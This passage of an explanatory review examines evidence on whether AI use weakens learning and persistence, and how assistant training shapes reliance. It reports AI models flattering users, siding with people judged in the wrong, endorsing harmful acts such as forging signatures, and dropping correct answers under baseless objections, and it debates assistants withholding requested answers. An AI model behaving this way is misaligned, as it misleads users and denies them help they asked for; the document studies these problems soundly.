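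In Experiment 3, people who had used AI did worse on the test than the control group and skipped more questions. Both differences were statistically clear, but there were few skips. The AI group skipped roughly 20 of 255 questions, counting answers given in under five seconds, and the control group skipped two or three of 249. The evidence that people do worse after using AI is therefore stronger than the evidence that they give up more often.

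People don't lose reading skills in fifteen minutes, and they can't learn much from five practice questions, so the reading result probably reflects less effort. With fractions, the control group may have learned something from practising 11 or 12 problems by themselves. Skipping does not explain the whole gap, because people who had used AI also solved fewer of the problems they attempted. They may have learned less, or they may have tried less hard without giving up completely.

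Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might persist less, though they tested neither. One is that an AI that finishes tasks in seconds changes people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder. The other is that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. Participants may also just have been annoyed at losing a helpful assistant without warning, which is worse than losing a panel of familiar examples. Researchers could check this by warning people beforehand or waiting a day before the test. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, so they can't say whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it grows with regular use.

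### Who lost most

After Experiment 2, people in the AI group reported how they had used it.

| | Share of AI group | Solved on the test | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly asked for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Did not use the AI | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group, for comparison | – | 77% | 7% |

The losses were concentrated among people who asked for answers, but this does not show that asking for answers caused them, because people chose how to use the AI. Those who ignored it solved 12 percentage points more than the control group, although neither group had used AI. Ignoring the AI would not have improved their fraction skills, so they were probably better at fractions, or more motivated, from the start. The groups did not differ significantly on the first test, but it had only three easy problems. If stronger participants tended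 to ignore the AI, weaker ones were more likely to ask it for answers, and some of their shortfall would have appeared anyway.

The random assignment supports a more modest estimate. If having the AI available made no difference to the 12% who didn't use it, the average gap of six points came entirely from the 88% who did. Those users would then have lost about seven points on average, across all the ways they used it.

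### Hints, answers and learning

The students in Bastani and colleagues' experiment had more reason to try, because both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades. The four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. The researchers assigned whole classrooms to the plain chatbot, the hint-giving tutor or no AI. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, so a student who had understood the practice should have recognised the method. Students with the chatbot probably did worse because they had never learned the method.

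The study found no clear sign that students had learned the chatbot's mistakes. The chatbot was right only 51% of the time when the researchers sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?" But where it made more logical errors on a practice problem, its users did not do significantly worse on the matching exam problem. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students mainly used it as a crutch. If so, a more accurate chatbot would not remove the problem and would give students more reason to copy.

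Unlike the chatbot, the hint-giving tutor had instructions not to give answers away, and it was supplied with the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes. The experiment can't show which of these differences protected students. The tutor more than doubled practice scores but did not measurably raise exam scores. Students misjudged the effects of both tools. Those with the tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they would have without it, and those with the chatbot did not think they had learned less.

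Later studies give little support to a general rule that AI tutors should withhold answers. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, reviews research on AI in schools and universities and was published by Stanford's AI Hub for Education in November 2026. It describes a study in which Cao and colleagues compared two ways of giving 199 American college students feedback from GPT-5. Some got the correct answer and an explanation immediately, while others first got encouragement and hints. Students who got the answer immediately scored higher on a later test, although the others felt more independent and reported more mental effort.

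An explained answer may teach more than a vague hint. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people in which those who got mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with about 2% for those who got no help. Bastani's hint-giving tutor had teachers' notes for each problem, so the quality of its hints may have mattered as much as withholding answers.

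Walker and colleagues found strong evidence of cause and effect in 52 of the 1,686 papers in the Stanford repository. Of the 868 papers added since October 2025, 201 were randomised trials or close substitutes, and only 32 of those had such evidence. In the Education Week article *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, Schwartz (2026) reports that some uses of AI looked more promising than others, but almost all came with caveats.

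Walker and colleagues conclude that AI seems more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, although neither use helps consistently. Contractor and Reyes found a similar contrast in an experiment in which 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical topic and wrote an essay about it. Students with AI knew more than those with traditional resources, both immediately and a week later. Students who mainly had the AI draft their essays wrote better ones, but the advantage disappeared on a later essay written without AI. This second comparison is weaker because students chose what to ask the AI for, as they did in Liu and colleagues' usage groups.

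One of the studies in the review, by Rismanchian and colleagues, is less artificial than these experiments because it uses records from an online mathematics platform. Students can paste a problem written in words into a chatbot much more easily than a problem that involves a graph. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time practising the written problems relative to the graph problems, and did relatively worse on written problems in supervised tests. Both changes would be expected if students had been pasting in the written problems and learning less from them, but this explanation is an inference because nobody recorded whether they used a chatbot.

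Summaries that combine many studies of AI in education are currently a poor guide to such questions. Barshay (2026) reports in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* that an audit of such summaries found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed.

### Programmers learning a new tool

Workers also have to learn on the job, often while trying to finish a task. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete two short tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code. Half had an assistant running GPT-4o, which could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. None of them had used Trio before the study, so a low score could not mean that they had lost the skill.

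Programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The programmers with AI finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The largest gap in quiz scores was on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which may be how they learned to do it.

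From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of using the assistant.

| How programmers used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
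| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as programmers without AI, while the 12 in the first three rows averaged about 33%. These groups are small and people chose their own approach, so the figures can't show that asking for explanations protects learning. They suggest that people can learn without writing the code themselves, since the highest scores came from two people who had the AI write it first.

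Shen and Tamkin paid participants a flat fee and told them to work as fast as they could, which may have made the loss larger than it would be for someone who wants to learn. But these programmers had to type each question and often spent minutes deciding what to ask. An agent that does the whole task from one instruction would leave them even less to think about.

Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies also show how hard it is to keep a control group from using AI. On one online platform, about a third of the control group used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. They then switched platforms and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked participants not to use outside help and required answers as fractions to discourage calculator use, but some participants may still have had help on the "unaided" questions.

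### Can experts lose a skill they already have?

To find out whether AI erodes an existing skill, researchers need to study people who have used AI for months. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors who use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors worked at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to mark suspicious areas on the screen, but they still did some examinations without it.

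*Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI in clinical reasoning mentioned earlier, reports that the study covered 1,443 of these unaided examinations by 19 experienced doctors. It also reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

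A fall of that size would matter to patients, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the AI, so other factors may have contributed, such as a change in the mix of patients or seasonal variation in detection. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), advised caution about concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

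A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period when they had a similar AI. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
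|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no reliable difference between either group's detection rate before AI and its rate afterward. For experienced doctors, the result is compatible with a fall of up to about five points, so it doesn't rule out a smaller fall than the one in the Polish study. Their detection rate also didn't clearly change while they had the AI. They may have paid little attention to it, and so had little opportunity to become dependent on it.

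The results for the less experienced doctors are harder to interpret. These doctors had done between 100 and 1,000 examinations before the trial and were still learning, so one might expect them to improve over the next two years even without AI. After adjustment, their performance had hardly changed. They may have already reached their limit, or the AI may have kept them from improving. Only a comparison with similar doctors who never had the AI could show which. Some of the less experienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase, one as few as 14.

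Wang and Baiocchi's trial design would fill this gap in both studies by comparing people who lose access to an algorithm with people who never had it. Until someone runs such a trial, the main evidence that AI erodes experts' skills is one before-and-after comparison that a later study did not confirm.

### What people report about their own thinking

Surveys reach many more workers than experiments do, but they measure what workers report rather than what they can do. In Lee and colleagues' 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers, as Shen and Tamkin describe it, workers reported putting in less mental effort when they used generative AI. The survey is often cited as evidence that AI weakens critical thinking, but a useful tool should reduce effort, and reduced effort doesn't show that the workers had become less able to think. Finding that out would require testing their ability.

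Gerlich's 2025 survey linked frequent AI use with weaker critical thinking. The causation could run the other way, since people who dislike or struggle with critical thinking have more reason to let an AI do it. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), most of the junior software developers interviewed thought they learned less deeply with AI, and one felt they would never be as good as someone who grew up without it. They may be right, but people can misjudge how much they have learned, as Bastani's students did.

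*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025) reports an essay-writing experiment, which is a stronger design than a survey. Walker and colleagues' review cites it as finding that American undergraduates who had used AI did worse without it, but Liu and colleagues list it among studies limited by small samples. The paper's subtitle refers to an "accumulation of cognitive debt", which suggests lasting harm that builds up with use. Researchers would need to follow many more people for much longer to establish that.

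Companies that run AI systems have data covering months of use by millions of people. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that these data mostly show how people use the abilities they already have, and little about whether they are developing new ones. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but not on that scale. The paper argues that if AI were eroding learning widely, existing data would be unlikely to show it, but it does not claim that this is already happening.

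### Is losing the skill a fair trade?

Even a real loss of skill may be worth accepting. Edutopia's *Powerful Studies to Read on Artificial Intelligence* recalls earlier fears about new tools and points out that "calculators didn't destroy math". Few people today can calculate a square root by hand, and hardly anyone minds. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre made a similar argument about colonoscopy, saying that if AI helps doctors find more cancer overall, it doesn't matter that they find less without it.

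Whether the trade pays depends partly on how often the AI is available. If it is available for a share *a* of cases, the trade improves results on average when

a × gain with the AI > (1 − a) × loss without it

Suppose that, compared with before the AI arrived, doctors find adenomas in four more patients per hundred when they have it and in six fewer when they don't, the latter being the drop seen in the Polish study. They would then find adenomas in more patients overall if the AI is available for more than 60% of examinations. A hospital whose system rarely fails would easily meet this condition. A doctor who also works at a clinic without the AI might not, and fewer patients at that clinic would have their adenomas found.

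The gain from AI has to be measured after doctors' skill has faded, because they also need that skill when the AI is present but wrong. Suppose a doctor alone finds 80 of 100 adenomas and the AI marks 90. A skilled doctor might find five of the ten that the AI misses, for a total of 95, while a doctor who has lost the skill finds two, for a total of 92. Using the AI is still better than not using it, but using it and keeping the skill is best, so losing the skill is justified only if finding those three extra adenomas isn't worth the practice needed to keep it. Bastani and colleagues cite a precedent from aviation, where the American regulator advised pilots to limit their use of autopilot so that they could still fly safely if it failed.

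Checking an AI's work can require the same skill that people stop practising. Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap in the ability to spot errors, which programmers need to review AI-written code. Calculators seldom raise this problem, because they almost never make mistakes and the user still decides which calculation to do. A chatbot can also choose the method, and someone who has never learned the subject may not notice if the method is a poor one.

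How much a person loses by handing a skill to AI also depends on what they still have to learn. Liu and colleagues accept that people could leave fractions to a calculator, but argue that children need to master them before they can understand algebra. An accountant who forgets long division loses little, but a child who never learns fractions may be unable to follow the next five years of mathematics. The same could apply at work if junior programmers need practice on simple code before they can judge the design of a large system.

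Some people who rely on AI lose no skill when it is gone, because they never had the skill themselves. Shen and Tamkin describe research by Wiles and colleagues on consultants without technical training, who could do data science with AI but not once it was taken away. Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an exoskeleton. A company that always gives such consultants the AI may have no reason to teach them data science. This will be true of more skills as AI systems become more reliable and better at checking one another's work.

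Persistence is harder to do without, because people need it for whatever the AI can't do. A calculator takes over arithmetic without making anyone less willing to work through a difficult contract. If using AI made people give up sooner in general, better AI would not compensate for that on tasks the AI still couldn't do. But Liu and colleagues tested people only on the kind of problem the AI had just been solving for them. Nobody yet knows whether people who give up sooner on fractions would also give up sooner on a difficult contract.

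## How assistants are trained to treat reliance

In Liu and colleagues' fractions experiment, most people in the AI group mainly asked for answers, and the AI supplied them. An assistant could instead offer a hint, explain its reasoning or ask what the person wants to learn. How developers train an assistant influences which of these it does.

### Training on what users like

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further, often using people's judgements of its replies. In one common method, people compare pairs of replies, and a second model, called the preference model, learns to predict which reply people will prefer. Developers train the assistant to write replies that the preference model scores highly.

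Suppose a student asks for help with an equation. Reply A solves it and reply B gives a hint. Asked immediately, 60% of users prefer A, so the odds that a user prefers it are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If these are the only possible replies, a standard form of the training has this result:

odds of giving A after training = odds before × (odds that users prefer A)^(1/β)

Here β sets how strongly training keeps the assistant close to its earlier behaviour. If the assistant used to solve the equation half the time and give a hint the other half, and β is 0.1, the odds of solving it become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The assistant now solves the equation 98% of the time, although 40% of users would have preferred a hint. Nobody intended to make students dependent, but the training used ratings that users gave within seconds, without any record of how they did in the next week's exam.

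Flattery can spread in the same way. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days of its release because the update flattered users. The company later said that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that training now often also includes examples generated from written statements of how a model should behave, but that human feedback still plays a central role.

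### How agreement affects people's judgement

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI to agree with users or flatter them too much. The Decoder describes a case in which someone asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top-voted human reply on Reddit said visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply called the intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

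In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time on 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the person's actions in 39% of cases, and the models' average rate was 48% higher, apparently meaning percentage points.

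The models also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful actions such as forging a signature. That rate counts only replies that clearly endorsed or clearly criticised the action. Only about 1,430 of a typical model's 6,560 replies did either, so it explicitly endorsed roughly one harmful action in ten.

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or criticised them.

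| Agreeing reply compared with critical reply | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much people felt they were in the right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after an agreeing one. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not measurably protect their judgement.

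The live chats are harder to interpret because there was no neutral chatbot. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), one chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. The 25% gap therefore combines the effects of flattery and criticism, and some of the criticism may have been undeserved. The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm because other people had already judged who was at fault.

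Participants rated the agreeing replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they also said they were 13% more likely to use the agreeing chatbot again for similar questions. Cheng and colleagues did not track whether anyone came back, and a person can want to return without being cognitively dependent. But developers can train assistants to earn ratings like these, which would probably make the assistants more sycophantic.

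Companies also risk annoying users when they withdraw an agreeable model. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that OpenAI ended access to GPT-4o in February 2026, when it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy. The company had meant to retire it the previous August but kept it after users protested. Those users may have liked the model for reasons other than its sycophancy.

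### When users disagree with the model

An assistant that tends to please users may also give up a correct answer when the user objects. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 210 questions and then challenged each answer with scripted objections that contained no evidence. Some disputed the claim ("That's completely false") and others disputed the model's right to advise ("You're not qualified to advise on this"). Llama 3.3 70B, one of the 14 models, classified all 32,340 replies, including its own.

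| What the model did after the objection | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Kept its claim | 65.0% |
| Softened or modified it | 18.4% |
| Dropped it | 15.1% |
| Replaced it with another claim | 1.5% |

The models were much more accommodating in tone than in substance. They validated the user in 85% of replies, for example by praising the objection, and explicitly pushed back in only 2.3%. A third of the replies contained an apology, but 59% of those kept the original claim, so a user who takes an apology to mean that the model has reconsidered will often be wrong.

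On factual questions, about 96% of the first answers were correct, so a model that dropped its claim was usually making a mistake. Across all the questions, the share of claims that models dropped ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small DeepSeek model, and more capable models did not consistently keep their claims more often. When users objected that advice could cause harm, GPT-5.2 kept its claim 24.5 percentage points less often than usual, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its claim 19.9 points more often.

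These rates do not show whether challenging a model is a good way to check its answers. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, keeps 95% of its right answers when challenged, and keeps 40% of its wrong ones. An answer that survives a challenge is then about 96% likely to be right, up from 90% before the challenge. If the model instead keeps right and wrong answers equally often, a surviving answer is still 90% likely to be right. Researchers would need many wrong first answers to tell these two kinds of model apart, and Alnasser and colleagues had few on the factual questions, the only ones they checked for correctness.

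When users challenged its advice, a model referred them to someone else in 57% of replies about health and 49% of replies about law, compared with 6% of replies to factual questions overall. A referral may protect someone who has relied on the AI too much, but it is little help to someone who can't afford a lawyer.

The classifications are approximate. Two human experts agreed only 69% of the time about what had happened to the model's claim, mostly because they disagreed about how far it had changed. Each conversation also ended after one objection, so the study can't show which models would have given way to a more persistent user.

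### Conversations in which people hand over their judgement

Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, looked for signs of lost judgement in 1.5 million conversations with its assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. In one pattern, people asked Claude to write complete romantic messages and seem to have sent them word for word. Some users later regretted sending messages Claude drafted and said things like "it wasn't me".

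A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these harms. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard because it counts "mild" and "moderate" as a match.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
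|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Severe user vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |
| Signs that beliefs had actually become distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs that people had acted against their values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms: relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same: health and wellness | About 5% |
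| The same: software development | Below 1% |

Severe cases are rare, but on a service with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort beliefs. The rates of actual harm are probably underestimates, since people who regret a decision may never return to the chat to mention it.

Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by agreeing sycophantically. Users often sought this agreement and returned with more elaborate claims each time Claude agreed. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received more thumbs-up than average. This fits the worry about training on ratings, but people who have long, personal conversations may simply give more thumbs-up. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm also became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025,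 perhaps because different people were giving feedback.

### What developers say they want

Anthropic trains Claude using a document it calls a constitution, which describes the character it wants Claude to have. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes acceptable reliance as the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Its example is someone who asks for a piece of code and may not want to learn how to write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in their interest. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

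Askell and colleagues also want Claude to encourage "independent thinking over reliance on Claude". One reason is that Claude talks to so many people that promoting its own views could make society's opinions more uniform. But Askell and colleagues accept that it can be healthy to depend on an AI without checking everything, as people do with a good doctor or an encyclopedia, if the source is reliable and people's trust responds to how reliable it is. This is close to what Lee and See call calibrated trust.

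OpenAI's documents put more emphasis on the user's freedom to choose. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* describes the assistant as a tool for empowering users and aims to maximise their autonomy where this is safe and feasible. It also discourages replies that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. When OpenAI introduced an earlier version in February 2025, it said its models should help users "make their own best decisions", which could include giving critical feedback. *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026) quotes the February version, which says the assistant "may politely push back" against requests that run counter to the user's interests. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI commits to optimising for users' benefit, and not for revenue or for time on its site that does not benefit them.

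These documents describe how the companies intend their assistants to behave, which isn't evidence of how they do behave. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution. Sharma and colleagues analysed conversations from a month before Anthropic published the constitution, so their findings can't show whether it has made a difference.

### Modes that hold back the answer

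In a learning mode, the assistant gives hints or asks questions instead of solving the problem. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, from May 2024, includes an early example in which a developer tells the model to tutor a 14- or 15-year-old in mathematics and to guide the student one step at a time. If the student asks for the full solution, the developer's instruction takes precedence. ChatGPT's study mode, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, instead lets students turn it on themselves and turn it off mid-conversation.

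The closest thing to a test of these modes is Bastani and colleagues' experiment, in which the hint-giving tutor neither lowered nor raised exam scores, but those students did not choose their tutor. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, where people could ask for whatever they liked, far more wanted answers than hints. A voluntary mode may therefore attract mostly people who would have asked for hints anyway.

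No published trial seems to have measured how often students switch a learning mode off. Researchers could turn the mode on by default for a random half of students, let everyone change the setting, and test them all without AI some weeks later. They would need to compare the two full groups, including students who changed the setting, because otherwise the most motivated students would make the mode look better than it is.

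### A request for finished code

If someone asks an assistant for a script that removes duplicates from their customer list, how it should respond depends on the information it has about that person.

| What the assistant knows | A sensible reply |
|---|---|
| The person runs a shop and wants to send a newsletter today | The script, with instructions for running it |
| The person has said they are learning to program for a new job | An offer to let them try first, or the script with an explanation of each part |
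| The person is a student, and their teacher has set the assistant to give hints | A hint about how to compare two rows |
| Nothing | The script, with a one-line offer to explain how it works |

For the last row, Askell and colleagues suggest imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message and choosing the best reply for all of them. Suppose 100 of them want to learn and a lesson takes five minutes. Teaching everyone would waste a total of 75 hours for the other 900, so it would be worthwhile only if each learner gained the equivalent of more than 45 minutes from the lesson.

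If a one-line offer takes five seconds to read, all 1,000 people together would spend less than an hour and a half reading it. Even if only half the learners accepted it, teaching everyone would be better only if the lesson were worth more than about 88 minutes to each learner. That seems unlikely for a script like this, but it might be true of a first-year student's introduction to programming, which is one reason for a teacher to set a different default.

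People who are given code can still learn from it by asking about it afterwards, as the most successful group in Shen and Tamkin's experiment did. Even if the shop owner never wants to program, they need to know some things about how the script works. For example, if it treats rows with the same email address as duplicates, it will delete the row for one member of a couple who share an account. An assistant that mentions this helps the owner decide whether to rely on the script.

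### The charge of paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for their own good. Critics can argue that an assistant does this when it teaches someone who asked for a finished product:

1. An adult is entitled to decide which skills to learn.
2. Someone who asks for finished code has made that decision.
3. An assistant that gives a lesson instead replaces their decision with its own.
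4. It knows very little about their life, so its decision is likely to be worse.
5. It should therefore deliver the code.

Askell and colleagues accept much of this. They want Claude to treat people as intelligent adults, describe paternalism and moralising as disrespectful, and deny that an unhelpful reply is automatically safe. They would reply that the standard is the person's own view on reflection, not Anthropic's. This answers the second step, because people don't always endorse what they ask for. Some users, for example, regretted sending messages Claude had written. Giving people whatever they rate highly isn't neutral either, since it also shapes what they learn.

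This defence requires the assistant to guess what someone would think on reflection, and such a guess can justify almost any refusal. A person who has twice asked for just the code has given better evidence of what they want than the assistant's guess. The defence is much stronger for honest disagreement and offers of help, which leave the decision with the user, than for withholding something they asked for. For example, if someone asks for an opinion on leaving their rubbish behind, it is not paternalistic to tell them they should have taken it home.

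Withholding an answer is easier to defend when the person asked the assistant in advance to do so. A student might turn on a learning mode on Sunday, then demand the solution on Thursday night. Both choices are the student's, so the assistant could remind them of Sunday's decision, ask whether they have changed their mind, and accept their reply. This slows the student down a little but leaves them in control.

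The companies also let users change some of the assistant's behaviour. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, OpenAI's February 2025 rules made the instruction not to be sycophantic a user-level default, which users can override. This respects the wishes of someone who wants encouragement before a job interview. But a person with a growing delusion may also ask for agreement, and that agreement could weaken the judgement they need to change the setting back. The case for letting users decide is strongest when all they can lose from a bad choice is time or a skill they can relearn.

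### Scoring assistants for dependence

Developers could use methods from several of these studies to test an assistant before releasing it. Cheng and colleagues measure how often an assistant endorses what users have done, and Alnasser and colleagues measure how it responds to objections. Sharma and colleagues' scale includes reliance, which it rates as severe when a user says that they can't get through the day without the AI. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The model sometimes preferred the reply with more potential to disempower the user, so training an assistant with it would not reliably discourage such replies.

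All of these methods score conversations, not what people can do afterwards. This matters most for technical work. Sharma and colleagues exclude most loss of skill from their definition of disempowerment, pointing out that someone with satellite navigation loses little by forgetting how to navigate by the stars. Their screening also removes purely technical conversations. Although about 40% of the conversations concerned software development, a programmer who could no longer find errors without Claude might never appear in their figures, so the low rate for software is not evidence that programmers are keeping their skills.

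A simple score can also reward the wrong behaviour. An assistant could do well by giving hints instead of writing the shop owner's script if the test gave credit for every hint, or by defending its mistakes if the test gave credit for standing firm. Pairs of cases would be harder to game. The test could include the same request for code from someone who wants to learn and someone who doesn't, or the same objection to a right answer and a wrong one, and give credit only when the assistant handled both cases correctly.

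A good score on such a test would be only a prediction about users. To check that prediction, researchers could randomly assign people to high-scoring or low-scoring assistants for several months, then compare how well the two groups work without an assistant.
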